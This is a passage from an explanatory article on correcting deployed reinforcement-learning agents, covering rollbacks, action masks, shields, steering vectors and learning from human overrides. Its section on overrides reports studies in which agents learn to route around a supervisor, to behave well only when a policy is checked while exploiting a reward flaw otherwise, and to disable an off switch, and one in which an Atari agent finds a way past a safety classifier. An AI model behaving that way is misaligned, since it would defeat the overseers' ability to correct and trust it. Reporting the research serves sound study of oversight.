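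The researchers chose to update the network on fairly small batches of experience, and found that larger batches delayed the collapse of ordinary training. The method's advantage over others may therefore be smaller for an operator with plenty of data. In a harder test of how much the method slows training, on a simulated humanoid, training took about 6% longer. The method made little difference on ten robot-arm tasks that didn't change. The researchers don't claim that it copes with changes in the reward, as the warehouse operator needs it to.

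Whether to reset the whole network or only a little remains unsettled. Maheshwari and colleagues favour full resets because they remove all accumulated damage, including kinds nobody has identified, while McCutcheon and colleagues favour small ones because large changes to the weights can themselves cause a collapse. Neither team tested the other's approach. Maheshwari's team compared AltNet with full resets and ensembles, and McCutcheon's team compared their calibrated method with resets of single neurons and a technique that shrinks all weights equally.

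Other evidence is mixed. In Kim and colleagues' maze tasks, resetting every layer worked better when the agent had to explore a lot, while resetting only the last two layers worked marginally better in easier tasks. *PRIME* (2026), a paper on drones that provide emergency communications, found that a softer change to inactive neurons performed as well as a hard reset when the same method decided when to apply each. The best choice probably depends on how much of the old network is still useful and whether another trained network can act in the meantime.

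### When a rollback is enough

A rollback also replaces an agent's weights, but with saved ones that already work. It is quick and needs no new learning, so it is usually better than a reset when a good checkpoint was saved before the fault appeared. In 2025, for example, OpenAI replaced an overly flattering version of GPT-4o with an earlier version that behaved better.

Restoring an earlier checkpoint can't fix a fault that was there all along. The delivery robot has preferred the aisle since it first went into service, so every version saved since then would take the same route, and any version from before then wouldn't have finished learning. The same applies to loss of plasticity if the damage happened early in training, because most of the checkpoints will share it.

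The choice of checkpoint depends on when the cause of the fault arose, which may be long before anyone noticed the fault. In the earlier example of the yard behind the warehouse, the robot began taking a bad route after one exploratory trip. Restoring a checkpoint from the day before would make it use the aisle again, but would also restore the false value of 9 for the yard, so the robot could make the same mistake again if it kept exploring.

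The operator therefore also has to decide what to do with the replay buffer. In this case the buffer should stay, because the recorded trips show that the yard is worth only 2 points. If a broken sensor had caused the fault, the buffer would still contain the sensor's readings, and the restored agent would learn from them again unless the operator removed them.

### Teaching a new network from the old policy

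Sometimes the operator wants a different network, such as a larger one or one with the normalisation that prevents values from inflating. The old weights won't fit it, but the operator can still train it with the old policy as its teacher. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this called QDagger.

The new network, the student, starts by training on the old agent's stored experience. It then begins to act and trains on its own experience. In both phases it tries to reduce

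value error − λ × Σ π_old(a) ln π_new(a)

The value error measures how badly the student predicts rewards. The sum compares the two policies' action probabilities, and the weight λ sets how much imitation counts. If the old robot takes the aisle 90% of the time, a student that chooses evenly between the routes has an imitation penalty of 0.69, while copying the 90% exactly gives the lowest possible penalty, 0.33. As training continues, λ falls to zero, so the student can depart from the old policy wherever other actions earn more reward.

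Agarwal and colleagues tested this on ten Atari games. Each teacher had trained for 400 million frames, which took a week on one graphics processor. Each student trained for 10 million frames and had the teacher's guidance for only the first 6 million. The students beat their teachers in 75% of runs, while an agent trained from scratch for the same time reached about 39% of the teacher's score. Several other methods did well until the guidance stopped and then deteriorated. Jump-Start was no better than training from scratch, perhaps because the old policy handled the start of each episode and the student never learned to recover from its own early mistakes.

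The benefit varied in other tests. With a more modern Atari network, teaching saved about 50 million frames, or 48 hours of computation. On a simulated running humanoid, the student led for the first 10 million steps, but a network trained from scratch then caught up. In a simulation of steering stratospheric balloons, the teacher was a controller that had taken 40 days to train. One new type of network matched it and another surpassed it after 10 to 12 hours of training, but fine-tuning the old controller worked better than either.

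Fine-tuning is therefore worth trying first if the old network can still learn and its design is adequate. Fine-tuning wasn't enough on the humanoid task, because the old agent got worse as its training continued. Teaching a new network the old agent's skills takes much less computation than training one from scratch, so large projects tend to look for ways to carry skills over. OpenAI Five's engineers did so repeatedly during ten months of training, although they later trained a second version from scratch.

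Agarwal and colleagues warn that a student can learn its teacher's faults along with its skills. In their tests, two teachers with similar scores produced students that performed differently, so the teacher's behaviour matters as well as its score. As with replayed examples, the warehouse operator would have to leave the aisle decision out of the imitation term and use the old policy only for skills that are still wanted, such as steering and docking.

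## Can behaviour be changed while the weights stay fixed?

An operator can change an agent's behaviour without changing its weights, either by modifying the actions the network outputs before the agent takes them or by altering the network's activations while it runs. Fine-tuning, resets and teaching a new network all produce new weights, and the operator then has to find out what else has changed.

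### Forbidding an action

An action mask is a list of the actions an agent may not take in its current state, and the software applies it at every step. If the agent compares action values, it takes the highest-valued allowed action. If its network outputs probabilities, the software sets the forbidden ones to zero and scales up the rest so they add up to 1.

When the operator masks the aisle, the delivery robot takes the outer route on its next trip. The 3-point penalty took 11 more aisle trips to produce the same change, and it worked only because the robot was still learning. The mask also has to apply to exploratory choices. If it applied only to the robot's highest-rated choice, a robot with ε = 0.1 would still enter the aisle on 5% of trips.

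A robot with fixed weights can get stuck if the mask is in the wrong place. Suppose the robot makes a new decision at every step, and the mask applies only at the entrance to the aisle, two steps from the start. The robot drives to the entrance, can't go in and turns back. At the start, its unchanged values still favour the aisle, so it drives to the entrance again and never delivers anything. The operator can prevent this by applying the mask where the two routes divide.

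If a pallet blocks the outer route, the mask leaves the robot with no route, so the operator needs to choose a fallback in advance, such as waiting at the base and calling for help. For drones, the survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a preset action such as braking or landing, or else allowing only the least risky action available. In the warehouse, the least risky way to make the delivery might be through the aisle, so the operator would have to decide whether that is ever acceptable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more elaborate fallback, a second policy trained to steer the agent away when the main policy is about to take it into a dangerous state.

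### Checking what an action could lead to

Some actions are harmless in themselves but make an accident unavoidable later. For example, a robot driving at full speed may be unable to stop before the aisle. A shield is a program that looks ahead for such cases and blocks any action that could lead to them.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that removes unsafe actions from the agent's options before it chooses. A shield can also act after the agent chooses, replacing the action if it is unsafe. Under the definition in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield changes an action only when necessary, so an agent that chooses safely behaves as if the shield weren't there. If the action is a number, such as a steering angle, the shield can change it to a nearby safe value.

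To guarantee that an agent never reaches an unsafe state, engineers first need a model of which states can follow each action. They mark the unsafe states, then mark any state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, depending on events outside the agent's control. They repeat this second step until there are no more states to mark. The shield allows only actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

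*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) uses a bouncing ball as an example. An agent has to keep the ball bouncing, but hitting it has an effect only when it is at least 4 metres up. If the ball will never again bounce that high, the agent can't keep it going, even though it is still moving, so a shield has to make the agent act before that point. The unshielded agent received a penalty of 1,000 whenever the ball stopped, but the policy it learned wasn't safe.

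Sometimes no action is completely safe. A gust of wind might always push a drone into a building, for instance. A shield can then allow an action if the probability of an accident within a certain number of steps stays below a limit, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The weakness of this rule is that the agent can use up the limit again and again. Suppose the robot has a steep shortcut with a 1% chance of tipping over, and the limit is 1%. The shield allows the shortcut every time, and after ten uses the chance of at least one accident is

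1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the agent a risk budget for the whole task. If the robot starts with a budget of 5%, one use of the shortcut reduces it to about 4%. Five uses carry a total risk of 4.9%, and the remaining 0.1% is too little for the robot to choose the shortcut outright again.

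Engineers seldom know the true probabilities, so the method uses recorded or simulated experience to calculate a range for each one, then plans for the worst case within those ranges. The resulting guarantee holds with high confidence, and the shield becomes less restrictive as data accumulates. In the experiments, an existing method that used a single best estimate for each probability sometimes broke the safety limit.

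Any such guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. If the model of the warehouse leaves out a side door, the shield won't protect against somebody who walks through it. According to the survey, however, engineers can leave out features that don't affect safety, such as a drone's destination. It also reports that current methods can handle billions of states, but some real applications would need far more.

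Adding a shield to a trained agent can also reduce its performance. Brorholt and colleagues found that agents trained with a shield from the start did better than agents given one only after training. An agent trained without a shield may have learned a policy that depends on actions the shield later blocks, like the robot that keeps returning to the aisle. It can't adapt to the shield while its weights are frozen. Further training would let it adapt, although the replaced actions would then become part of its experience.

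An agent with a good score may still need a shield. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent learning to cross a slippery grid beside lava reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Agents trained with a shield reached a high reward early and had only a few accidents.

### Correcting actions with a separate module

A mask suits a fault that an operator can describe as a forbidden action. Other faults are a matter of degree, such as driving slightly too close to the shelves. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc et al., 2025) corrects these with a second, smaller network that adjusts the agent's actions and leaves the original policy unchanged.

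The module learns from relative feedback. A person looks at an action and says whether it was right or should have been, for example, further to the left. This is easier than demonstrating the correct action, and it tells the module more than a simple "good" or "bad" would. From these answers the module learns to predict a small correction, φ, for any state s and action a. The software then applies it repeatedly:

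new action = old action + φ(s, old action)

The process stops when the correction becomes negligible or after a set number of rounds. If each round turns the robot by 2 degrees, it takes ten rounds to turn it by 20. Errors can build up because each round moves the action further from those the person originally judged. Schiavi and colleagues therefore collected further feedback on the corrected actions, retrained the module and limited the total correction.

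They first tested this on a simulated billiards player, after adding a constant error to its shots, shifting its view of the balls or tilting the table. The module adapted about ten times faster than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning eventually restored the original performance in full, but the module didn't, because the researchers had limited its corrections to 1 degree or less.

The other tests used a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a goal without collisions. Each module learned from about 500 pieces of feedback.

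| Situation | Success before correction | Success after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor rotated by 15 degrees | 72% | 82% |
| New preference for passing obstacles on one side | 80% | 83% |
| Very different building, corrections up to 60 degrees | 68% | 65% |
| Very different building, corrections up to 180 degrees | 68% | 61% |

The robot had succeeded 93% of the time with the sensor in its proper position, so the module recovered about half of the loss. The result for the new preference is the closest to the warehouse operator's problem. The robot passed obstacles on the left and right equally often before the correction, and on the preferred side 96% of the time after it.

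In the unfamiliar building, allowing large corrections raised the collision rate from 4% to 21%. A route-planning program succeeded 93% of the time when it could make corrections of up to 180 degrees, but only 73% of the time when limited to 60 degrees. The robot therefore needed large changes of direction, which the module couldn't learn reliably. This method is a poor way to get the delivery robot out of the aisle for the same reason, since no series of small, helpful adjustments leads from one route to the other.

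In most of their tests, Schiavi and colleagues used a program instead of a person to give feedback, so that the tests could be repeated. When they gave the feedback themselves, 500 answers took less than 40 minutes. They used those answers to guide the training of a new navigation policy, which then worked on a real robot, but they didn't use them to correct a policy that was already trained. A person's answers may be less consistent than a program's, so corrections based on human feedback could need more answers.

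### Steering an agent through a maze

Researchers can also change a decision while the network is still computing it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind on a network trained to find cheese in a maze.

During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes ignored it and headed for the corner. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time. Three distance measurements predicted its choice in 82% of cases, and it was more likely to go for nearby cheese.

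The researchers examined a layer about halfway through the network. Its 32,768 activations are arranged in 128 grids called channels, eleven of which showed where the cheese was. To test whether those eleven channels affected the agent's decisions, the researchers replaced their activations with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

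They then recorded the layer's activations with and without the cheese, and subtracted the second set from the first. The result was a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from a network's activations. Subtracting this "cheese vector" made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Subtraction probably hides the cheese from the rest of the network, while addition only confirms what the network has already detected. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

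Changing a single activation in one of the eleven channels could send the agent to a chosen place. This worked well near the path to the top-right corner and less well further away. Changing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other parts of the network must also have been tracking the cheese.

The experiment showed that changing a trained agent's activations can redirect it, but the vectors didn't correct its fault. An operator would want the agent to seek the cheese more and the corner less. Adding the cheese vector didn't make it seek the cheese more, and subtracting a similar vector for the corner didn't make it seek the corner less. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector did change its behaviour, but in ways that would make the fault worse.

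### Why comparing activations fails at a fork

A common way to build a steering vector is to average the activations over examples of wanted behaviour, then subtract the average over examples of unwanted behaviour. For the delivery robot, the operator could use trips by the outer route as the wanted examples and trips through the aisle as the unwanted ones.

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, explain why this can fail. Before the robot sets off, it is in the same state whichever route it is about to take. If its network uses only the current state, its activations h are also the same, so at the moment of decision the difference is

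h − h = 0

The activations differ later, once the robot is in the aisle or outside. A vector built from those differences represents where the robot is, so adding it at the start may not change which way the robot goes.

Their own method, Policy Gradient Steering, uses actions and rewards instead. The operator gives recorded behaviour a temporary reward, then calculates how a small change in each activation would have altered the probability of each action taken. The steering vector v is the average of

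(G − b) × ∇ₕ ln π(a|s)

G is the return under the temporary reward, and b is a baseline, such as the average return. The last part, ∇ₕ ln π(a|s), is the direction in which to change the activations h to make action a more likely. The vector moves in this direction for actions with above-average returns and in the opposite direction for actions with below-average returns. If another policy produced the recordings, an extra factor partly corrects for the difference between the two policies.

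Suppose the delivery robot chooses by softmax at temperature 1, so it takes the aisle on 88% of trips, and one activation in its network adds directly to the score of the outer route. For that activation, the last part of the formula is 0.88 for an outer trip and −0.12 for an aisle trip. The operator gives outer trips a reward of 1 and aisle trips −1, and sets b to 0. In 25 typical trips, 3 go outside and 22 use the aisle, so

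v = (3 × 1 × 0.88 + 22 × (−1) × (−0.12)) / 25 ≈ 0.21

Since v is positive, raising this activation makes the robot more likely to go outside.

The operator also has to decide how strongly to apply the vector. The software adds αv to the activations, where

α = √( 2B / (vᵀFv) )

B is the largest KL divergence allowed between the old and new policies. vᵀFv measures how quickly the action probabilities change as the activations move in the direction of v. With B = 0.1, α is about 6.5 and the robot's activation rises by 1.4. The robot then goes outside on 35% of trips instead of 12%.

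The formula is accurate only for small changes, and the true divergence in this example is about 0.14. The robot still drives through the aisle on 65% of trips. A larger budget would reduce that share, but a softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. Steering can therefore change the robot's preferences but can't ban an action, so an operator who needs a ban should use a mask.

Poupart and colleagues tested Policy Gradient Steering on a small grid with an upper and a lower route to the goal. The agent originally took the upper route with a probability of 0.43. Three methods based on comparing activations left this between 0.41 and 0.49, while Policy Gradient Steering raised it to 0.82 and fine-tuning raised it to 0.86. Policy Gradient Steering also reached 0.82 with just one recorded trip by each route. More recordings didn't reliably help, as the probability was 0.86 with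 16 trips and 0.72 with 32.

The software adds the same vector in every state, so it can also interfere with decisions that were already right. In the top-right square of the grid, the agent should move down to the goal. Steering reduced the probability of that move from 93% to 75%, and the agent more often tried to keep going up. The average route became only slightly longer, but a side effect like this could matter a lot in a place with real hazards.

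### Comparison with low-rank adapters and fine-tuning

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and can limit forgetting during fine-tuning. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. The adapter adds to these weights the product of two smaller tables of numbers, for example one of 1,000 by 4 and one of 4 by 1,000, so engineers train and store only 8,000 numbers. Removing the adapter restores the original network. A related method, ReFT, trains a small adjustment to the network's activations that depends on their current values.

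Poupart and colleagues compared these methods with their own and with fine-tuning, giving each a KL budget of 0.1 per change. They tested them on the grid, a chess network that imitates human players, and a simulated football team. In chess, they made a separate change for each of three tactics, using 40 puzzles per tactic, and then combined the changes. In football, they rewarded completed passes.

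| Method | Grid: probability of upper route | Chess: numbers stored | Chess: gain with three changes combined | Football: completed passes per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.43 | – | – | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.83 | 663,552 | 0.807 | 4.8 |
| Low-rank adapter | 0.75 | 46,080 | 0.803 | 32.0 |
| ReFT | 0.77 | 9,288 | 0.761 | 16.0 |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 0.80 | 1,152 | 0.804 | 29.8 |

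The chess gain is the average rise in the logarithm of the correct move's probability, so a gain of 0.8 means the probability roughly doubled. Steering matched fine-tuning here with less than 0.2% as many stored numbers. But fine-tuning's 663,552 numbers take up under 3 megabytes, so the saving matters mainly for much larger networks or for operators who keep many different changes. The methods ranked differently on two other versions of the chess network.

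Each of the three chess changes had a divergence budget of 0.1, but together they moved the policy by about 0.69. The improvement on each tactic was also at least 50% larger when all three changes were active. The changes probably overlap, with each making the network better at puzzles in general. An operator who has tested several vectors separately should therefore also test them together.

The football results are much less certain. The number of passes varied widely between matches. The team's average goal difference fell from 0.2 to −0.4 with both steering and the low-rank adapter, but there were too few matches to show whether these methods caused the drop. Fine-tuning did badly, but it had only three updates and the same small budget, so longer fine-tuning might still teach the team to pass.

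Steering for passes also backfired on one of the other teams, whose completed passes fell from 70 to 28 per match. Attempts to make teams win the ball back more often had almost no effect. Winning the ball back depends on several players at once, which makes it hard to work out whose actions led to it.

Poupart and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of layer matters. In chess, changing only the final part of the network made the combined result slightly worse than leaving the network unchanged. They also caution that a vector's effect on behaviour isn't enough to tell what it represents, and that solving puzzles isn't the same as playing well.

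For language models, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, looked at when steering can replace fine-tuning altogether. If fine-tuning changes a layer's weights from W to W + ΔW, the layer's output for an input h becomes

(W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔWh

Changing a layer's weights by ΔW has the same effect as leaving them alone and adding ΔWh to the layer's output, where h is its input. This addition depends on the input, so a fixed steering vector can't match it for every input. Adila and colleagues trained an adjustment that varies with the activations, as ReFT does, but applied it at the end of each block of layers. Their method's average accuracy came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, with only 0.04% as many trained parameters. It also did better than low-rank adapters.

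Adjusting a block's output still differs from fine-tuning. Each block adds the result of its computation to its input, and the adjustment changes their sum, while fine-tuning can change the computation alone. Training both kinds of change at once improved on either alone by up to 3.8%, provided that the researchers stopped them from learning the same thing. Like fine-tuning, these adjustments need training examples, so they reduce storage more than the amount of data needed.

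Steering and adapters also require access to the network's weights or internal activations. A company that uses another company's language model through an online service often doesn't have this access, but it can still block or replace the model's outputs and change the instructions in the system prompt.

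## What does a learning agent learn from being overridden?

When a supervisor overrides a frozen agent, the agent's weights stay the same. A learning agent does learn from the override, and what it learns depends on which action its software credits with the result.

Suppose the delivery robot is still learning, and a supervisor stands at the main entrance to the aisle, two steps from the base. Whenever the robot chooses to enter, the supervisor makes it stop and ends the trip. By then the robot has lost 2 points and delivered nothing. Its software can record this result against "enter", the action the robot chose, or "stop", the action it took. The robot learns that entering earns nothing if the software records "enter", but if it records "stop", the robot learns only that stopping earns nothing, and still rates entering as highly as before.

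### The modified-action model

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse this problem. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, which lists its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. Their Modified-Action Markov Decision Process adds one more function:

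P(a | π, s)

This is the probability that the agent ends up taking action a in state s when its policy is π. At the guarded entrance, the probability of "stop" is 1. The function can also describe an action mask, a worn motor, or a supervisor who first checks what the agent would do in other states.

Langlois and Everitt assume that the software records the action the agent took, then updates that action's value from the reward and the value of the next state, as in the earlier yard example. Learning algorithms differ in which value they use for the next state. Q-learning uses the highest action value in that state. Sarsa uses the value of a particular next action, either one drawn from the agent's own policy ("virtual Sarsa") or the one the agent actually took ("empirical Sarsa"). Other methods, such as evolution strategies, don't use action values. They try many policies and keep those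 with the highest return over whole episodes.

Suppose the aisle also has an unguarded side door. Using it makes the trip one step longer, so that route is worth 5. The outer route is still worth 4. At the main entrance, entering is worth 8 (10 for the delivery minus 1 for each of the 2 remaining steps) and stopping is worth 0.

| Method | Value of driving to the main entrance | What the robot learns to do |
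|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −2 + 8 = 6 | Keeps driving to the main entrance |
| Virtual Sarsa | −2 + 8 = 6 | Keeps driving to the main entrance |
| Empirical Sarsa | −2 + 0 = −2 | Uses the side door |
| Whole-episode return | −2 | Uses the side door |

With a learning rate of 0.1, empirical Sarsa lowers its estimate for the main entrance from 6 to 5.2 and then 4.48, so the robot switches to the side door after two stops. It then drives unsupervised past the people in the aisle. The Q-learning robot never delivers anything, but the supervisor can see what it is trying to do.

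Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa settle on the policy that would be best if nobody intervened. The proof requires a table of values and an agent that keeps taking every action in every state. A supervisor who blocks every attempt to enter breaks the second condition. The trained robot still values entering at 8 only because nothing updates that number. A new robot whose values start at zero would never learn that entering is worthwhile. In a neural network, the 8 could drift as other values change.

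Empirical Sarsa may never settle. Suppose a supervisor steps in only when the agent is certain to choose a particular action. The overrides make that action look bad, so the agent becomes less likely to choose it. The overrides then stop, the action looks best again, and the cycle can repeat.

### Avoiding the supervisor or deceiving it

An agent that optimises whole-episode return can also learn to mislead a supervisor. In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, an agent chose whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ended up in the other one. Doing the task properly earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 and 3. Before the agent acted in reality, a supervisor checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the task and the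 agent lost 3 points.

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere. The supervisor caught them, for an average reward of 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there, for an average of 0.6. Evolution strategies did the task properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, for an average of 2.7, compared with 1.8 for doing the task properly in both. Each method reached its own policy consistently in all 100 runs, though evolution strategies needed far more training. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably preferable despite its low reward, because its behaviour makes the flaw obvious.

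Ignoring overrides has a drawback, though. In another test, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it because they ignored this randomness just as they ignored supervisors' overrides. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky, but in a separate test they disabled their off switch.

Engineers can sometimes handle both cases correctly by choosing which action the software records. If it records the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it, Q-learning treats the damage as part of the environment and learns to avoid it. For a supervisor's overrides, the software should record the action carried out after the override. This doesn't work when the change to the action depends on what the policy would do in other states.

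The results also don't cover many current systems. Most language models are now trained with a family of algorithms that includes REINFORCE, an early member. In a further test, REINFORCE behaved differently from all four methods, and Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

Even a frozen agent can behave differently after an override if it has a memory. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied simulated drones that use their memory of earlier observations to avoid other aircraft. The memory kept updating while somebody else steered, and the drones were more likely to collide after they regained control. The best of three networks redesigned to account for interruptions reduced these collisions by 74% without making uninterrupted flights worse.

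### Four hours of human blocking

In an early experiment, *Trial without Error* (2018), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to let agents learn without a single serious mistake. They counted one outcome as a catastrophe in each of three Atari games: the paddle going near the bottom of the screen in Pong, the agent shooting its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and the agent losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

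A person watched each new agent for about four hours, with the game slowed down. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier on the person's decisions, and it took over the blocking for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without any catastrophes. The Pong classifier also worked on an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden area. In Road Runner, which has more ways to die, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but didn't stop.

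An earlier classifier for Road Runner had failed in a more worrying way, because the agent learned to get around it. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay part of the first level, where it could score more than on the second. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran to the top right corner and waited to be killed, which the classifier didn't flag as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting the training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

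For comparison, other agents received the penalties without the blocking once the person had left. They never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the reason was forgetting. The researchers counted how often a blocked agent still attempted a forbidden move:

| Agent's choices | Attempts per 1,000 episodes while learning | Attempts per 1,000 episodes with learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random | 12 | 3 |
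| Always its most likely action | 79 | 0 |

The agent had mastered the game, but while it kept learning, its probability of making a forbidden move varied between one in a billion and 30%. An operator therefore shouldn't remove an override from a learning agent just because the agent has stopped triggering it. Freezing the weights first is safer, and the operator can then check how often the agent still attempts the forbidden action.

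### Using the override as the reward

An override also carries information about what the supervisor wants. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses overrides as the only source of reward. The agent gets −1 for the step just before a supervisor intervenes and 0 for every other step. The supervisor must be more likely to intervene after a bad action than after a good one, but doesn't have to be good at the task.

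In three simulated tasks, on a scale where 100 is expert performance, agents averaged 97 when supervisors intervened after bad actions and 64 when they intervened at random. A supervisor who scored about 20 at controlling a walking robot still trained an agent that scored 103. After 20 minutes of training with a human operator, a real robot arm fitted a peg into a tight hole every time.

But an agent can avoid being stopped without doing its task, as the simulated lander did by staying away from the ground. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, once an agent avoids every stop, RLIF gives it no reason to prefer one remaining behaviour to another. The agent then favours only variety in its behaviour.

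Suppose the delivery robot takes the aisle on 88% of trips, takes the outer route on 11% and stays at its base on 1%. A supervisor stops it whenever it uses the aisle. The outer route and the base both avoid stops, so RLIF leads the robot to choose each half the time. Pronovost and colleagues' alternative, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), uses the old policy to choose between them. The robot used to take the outer route 11 times as often as it stayed at its base, so RIFT leads it to take the outer route on about 92% of trips.

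In RIFT, the agent acts until the episode ends or a supervisor stops it. The software records a reward of −1 for a stop and 0 for every other step. The agent then trains on all its records using residual Q-learning, which adds the new reward to the old policy's preferences, and the cycle repeats.

If the software records a stop as the end of the task, the agent learns that no reward can follow a stop. When the researchers tried this with no penalty for stops, the agent still learned to avoid them, and its success rate collapsed. RIFT therefore ends the episode at a stop but still counts the estimated value of the state that would have come next.

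The table shows how often the lander succeeded with different simulated supervisors, each meant to stop the lander after a clearly inferior action.

| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the lander immediately | 62% | 99% |
| Reacts 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Reacts 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of bad actions | 20% | 95% |
| Wrongly stops 80% of good landings | 47% | 92% |
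| Wrongly stops 99% of good landings | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's results varied widely between runs, so the differences between its rows are uncertain. The gap between the methods is large in every row except the last. RLIF did well when supervisors were strict enough to rule out most bad behaviour. RIFT's advantage was greatest when supervisors were lenient and the old policy was good. In one test, the supervisor's rule forbade the way an expert normally lands, and RIFT's agents learned to approach more slowly and circle back for a second attempt.

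When Pronovost and colleagues started RIFT from a policy that had learned only to avoid stops, the success rate stayed at about 50%, because that policy contained no other information about the task. The delivery robot would have the same problem if it had stayed at its base more often than it had taken the outer route.

### How people actually intervene

All of RIFT's supervisors were programs. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot through three tasks. When people stepped in, the robot's latest action was usually about as good as at other times. They were reacting to a lack of progress over the preceding steps, and their corrections were often worse than the best available action. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, also treats human takeovers as data of mixed quality.

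RLIF penalises the step just before the intervention, but the mistake may have come much earlier. RIFT performed well with a fixed delay, but nobody has shown that it performs equally well with real supervisors.

Teegavarapu and colleagues instead add a reward bonus to the human's corrective actions, to encourage the robot to try them. In a simple version of this, the bonus also raises the estimated value of the actions that led to the human's help, so the robot can learn to get stuck on purpose. Their method, Q-OIL, prevents this by keeping two sets of value estimates. The first includes the bonus and guides the robot's choices, and the second includes only the task reward. The first set takes the value of the next state from the second, so the bonus can't spread back to earlier actions. Success rates were 10–50% higher than with competing methods.

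### Replacing the human supervisor

Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour needed to train a classifier as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, it attempted a catastrophe only once in about 100,000 observations. Starting with that agent would have taken about 110 days. This is a problem for operators of deployed agents, which are usually already competent and rarely make serious mistakes.

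Learning directly from stops can take a lot of supervision too. RIFT's simulated agents trained for 2.5 million steps. At 0.8 seconds per step, a person would need 23 days without a break to watch every step. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, also point to human fatigue and slow reactions. Their method, AutoSERL, uses a single successful demonstration to guide a robot back when it goes wrong. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a system that reduced human interventions by 57% by detecting unproductive behaviour and steering the robot towards a more promising state.

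Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), learns when to help while the robot is learning its task. It chooses between leaving the robot alone, guiding it back towards a successful demonstration, and running a program that plans movements from the positions of objects. It also withdraws help at intervals to test what the robot can do by itself. Lin and colleagues compared four methods on a real robot arm across five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. In HIL-SERL, a human operator makes all the corrections.

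| Method | Average success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

Each success rate comes from 60 attempts per task, so the 6-point lead is less certain than the fall in human control. The robot also needed as much help as before. A program or a person, nearly always a program, took over from its policy for 56% of UniIntervene++'s training steps. People still had to step in early on, when the untrained policy could do something unsafe.

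Some of the work has also shifted to preparing the programs. Without the movement planner, success in the two tasks tested fell to zero. The planner matters because a robot may need to redo a step as well as return to the right path. In one attempt, AutoSERL's gripper closed without picking up a ring. The system guided the arm back to the demonstrated path, and the arm carried on without the ring. UniIntervene++ opened the gripper and tried again.

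These systems use the task's own reward to learn when to help, so they can correct a robot that is failing at its task but wouldn't keep the delivery robot out of the aisle.

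## What happened when companies corrected deployed language models?

Nobody can step in on each response from a chat model with hundreds of millions of users, as a supervisor can with a robot's actions. The company that runs the model has to change the model or the instructions it receives.

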